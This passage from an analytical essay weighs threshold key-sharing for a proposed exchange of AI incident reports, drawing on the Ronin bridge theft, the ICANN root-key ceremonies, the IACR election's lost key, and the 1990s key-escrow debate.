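3. The fifth validator belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, the DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attackers used it.

Ronin reported that the attackers controlled five private keys, but also that they used a back door to get the fifth validator's signature. If the second description is right, they may never have needed the fifth key, because the DAO's validator would sign whatever Sky Mavis's systems sent it. An exchange would have the same weakness if each holder's software automatically answered requests from the exchange's server, because anyone who took over the server could collect partial decryptions from all five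 holders. Refreshing the key shares wouldn't help, since the intruder wouldn't need to steal any. Someone at each holder would have to review every request, which would make opening a report slower.

Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). A higher threshold might have delayed legitimate withdrawals. The company later admitted making trade-offs "while racing for mainstream adoption", as Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security* reports.

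Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. An exchange for incident reports might never notice a theft, because copying a report leaves the original in place. It would need to log every request to open a report and have someone at each holder check the log.

Sky Mavis immediately raised the threshold to eight of nine and then replaced its own validators. The higher threshold made theft harder, but it also let any two validators block a withdrawal. The company also increased the number of validators to 11 and planned to have 21 within three months. The small number of validators, which the company had named as the root cause in its first updates, only partly explains the theft. Having 21 validators would have made the bridge no safer if one company had controlled 11 of them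 and a simple majority had still been enough to approve a withdrawal.

According to Ronin's announcement, the bridge reopened in June with rules that depended on the size of the withdrawal. Ordinary withdrawals needed approval from 70% of the validators, and those of $1 million or more needed 90%. Withdrawals of $10 million or more also needed review by a person, which could take seven days. Those below $10 million shared a daily limit of $50 million. An exchange could similarly limit how many reports its holders open in a day. This would slow an intruder who was abusing the normal procedure, but not one who had stolen enough key shares to decrypt the files alone.

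Sky Mavis reimbursed the users, partly with money from new investors, but did not replace 56,000 ether belonging to the Axie DAO while it worked with the police to recover the funds. Leaked reports have no equivalent remedy because nobody can make them secret again.

### Thresholds on paper and in practice

| Case | Threshold | What was enough to defeat or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Root key, February 2020 | 3 of 7 card holders at a site | One jammed safe, for three days |
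| Root key, April 2020 | 3 of 7 card holders at a site | ICANN's staff could have acted alone |
| IACR election | 3 of 3 trustees | One lost key |
| Ronin bridge | 5 of 9 validators | One break-in at Sky Mavis |

Nobody broke the cryptography in any of these cases. The IACR's system worked as designed and kept the votes secret, even from the IACR. The Ronin bridge released the funds because it received five valid signatures.

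The election fits the prediction that requiring every holder makes loss more likely, and Ronin fits the warning about common causes. Thieves had to compromise five of Ronin's nine validators, but Sky Mavis's four shared the company's systems, and the forgotten permission connected a fifth to them. A list of the validators and their owners would have shown that Sky Mavis held four, but not that it could act for a fifth. An exchange therefore needs to check who can act for each holder as well as who the holders are, and to repeat the check whenever someone grants a temporary permission.

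The root key supports the idea that rehearsed procedures keep a scheme working, but less clearly. By February 2020, ICANN had prepared for 40 ceremonies, and its routine maintenance found the fault before the participants gathered. But ICANN also had a second site and several weeks to spare, and either might have saved the ceremony without any rehearsal. The IACR had run electronic elections before and still lost a key. Practice seems to help most when it tests the part that might fail. If the trustees had decrypted a dummy vote just before the election opened, they would have found any share that was already missing and could have made new shares. A share lost during the voting would still have stopped the count.

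An exchange could run the same test every month with a made-up report. The holders would find lost shares while the remaining holders could still replace them, and the exchange would learn how long three holders take to respond at night or on a Sunday. The exchange couldn't have ICANN's margin of several weeks, because nobody can open an urgent report before it arrives.

### Objections from the key-recovery debate

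In the 1990s, the US government promoted key recovery so that it could read encrypted messages and files. Outside agents would hold the keys, or the means to recover them, for the police. In one early version, the Clipper chip, the government would have kept the master keys in escrow. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists examined the idea in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They concluded that such systems are inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than encryption without key recovery, even if several agents share the keys.

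Their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to an exchange. They considered access that was secret from the owner, available within two hours at any time of day, and built into most of the world's encryption. They also compared key recovery with a system in which no outsider could read anything. A developer that files an incident report wants somebody to read it, so it is fairer to compare an exchange with a single custodian who can read everything.

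| Objection | Does it apply to a voluntary exchange that opens reports by quorum? |
|---|---|
| Owners don't know when somebody reads their data | No, if the exchange tells senders about every opening |
| The system must serve millions of users and thousands of police forces | No |
| Agents store keys that users would otherwise destroy after a call | No for calls, but an exchange's old keys also need protecting |
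| Stored keys attract attackers | Yes |
| Insiders may abuse their access | Yes, though at least k holders would have to cooperate |
| Fast access leaves little time to check a request | Yes, for urgent reports |
| Splitting keys raises costs | Yes |
| Agents may go bankrupt, relax their security or change owners | Yes |
| Complicated systems contain hidden flaws | Yes |

One objection to splitting keys is the cost, because each agent needs its own secure premises and trained staff. Abelson and colleagues estimate that splitting a key in half at least doubles the agents' costs. By the same reasoning, five holders would cost at least five times as much as one, plus the cost of coordinating them.

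Their point about urgency is harder to resolve. Before releasing a key, an agent must confirm who is asking, check the court order and make sure it covers the right data and dates. A two-hour deadline encourages mistakes and helps people with forged requests. An exchange has no court orders to check, but its key holders would still have to decide whether a request was genuine before they could read the report. Meanwhile, developers would be waiting for a warning. Having several holders could make this worse if each assumed the others had checked.

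A holder's ownership can also change. Abelson and colleagues note that a customer's competitor may buy an agent that can still decrypt the customer's data. If a developer bought an evaluator that held one of the five shares, the purchase would immediately change the balance of the group. The exchange's contracts could require the evaluator to give up its share before the sale, and the others would then have to refresh theirs.

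Another objection is that everyone would use a single public key. Abelson and colleagues call this among the worst designs for robustness, because all the protected data depends on one key. Splitting the private key makes it harder to steal, but an intruder could instead replace the public key on the exchange's website with their own. Developers would then encrypt their reports to the intruder, and the five holders' shares would not protect those reports. Senders could guard against this by comparing the website's key with copies that each holder publishes separately.

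The example given with the warning about hidden flaws was the Clipper chip. America's National Security Agency designed the system behind it, and researchers found several weaknesses in that system after its introduction in 1993. Few AI organisations have as much cryptographic expertise as the agency.

Abelson and colleagues did accept secret sharing for a narrower purpose, as one way a business could keep access to its own stored data if an employee lost a key. In that case, the data's owner chooses who holds the shares and knows when they are used. A voluntary exchange is closer to this than to the Clipper chip. It would become more like the Clipper chip if a law forced developers to file reports and let the police open them without telling the senders.

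### Keys that guard an archive

The root key signs public data, and the signatures expire after a few months. If ICANN lost the key, replacing it would be difficult, but nobody would need the old key to read anything. The IACR's trustees needed their shares for a single vote count. The validators guarded whatever money was in the bridge at the time.

An exchange would have to protect every report until it destroyed it. Each new report would add to what a thief could read and what the exchange could lose. The group could limit the damage by making a new key pair every quarter, but it would have to keep the old shares as long as it kept the reports. After five years, five holders would have 20 shares each, or 100 in total. If the exchange destroyed reports after two years, each holder would need only about nine. NASA destroys its originals much sooner than that. Separate keys would help only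 if the holders kept their old shares offline, because an intruder could otherwise take all of a holder's shares at once.

ICANN can stream its ceremonies because the participants never see a secret. In April 2020, people could watch its staff use the cards on behalf of absent representatives. An exchange could publish the time at which three holders opened a report, but it couldn't let the public watch the analyst read it, so nobody outside the exchange could check in the same way whether the analyst had kept a copy.
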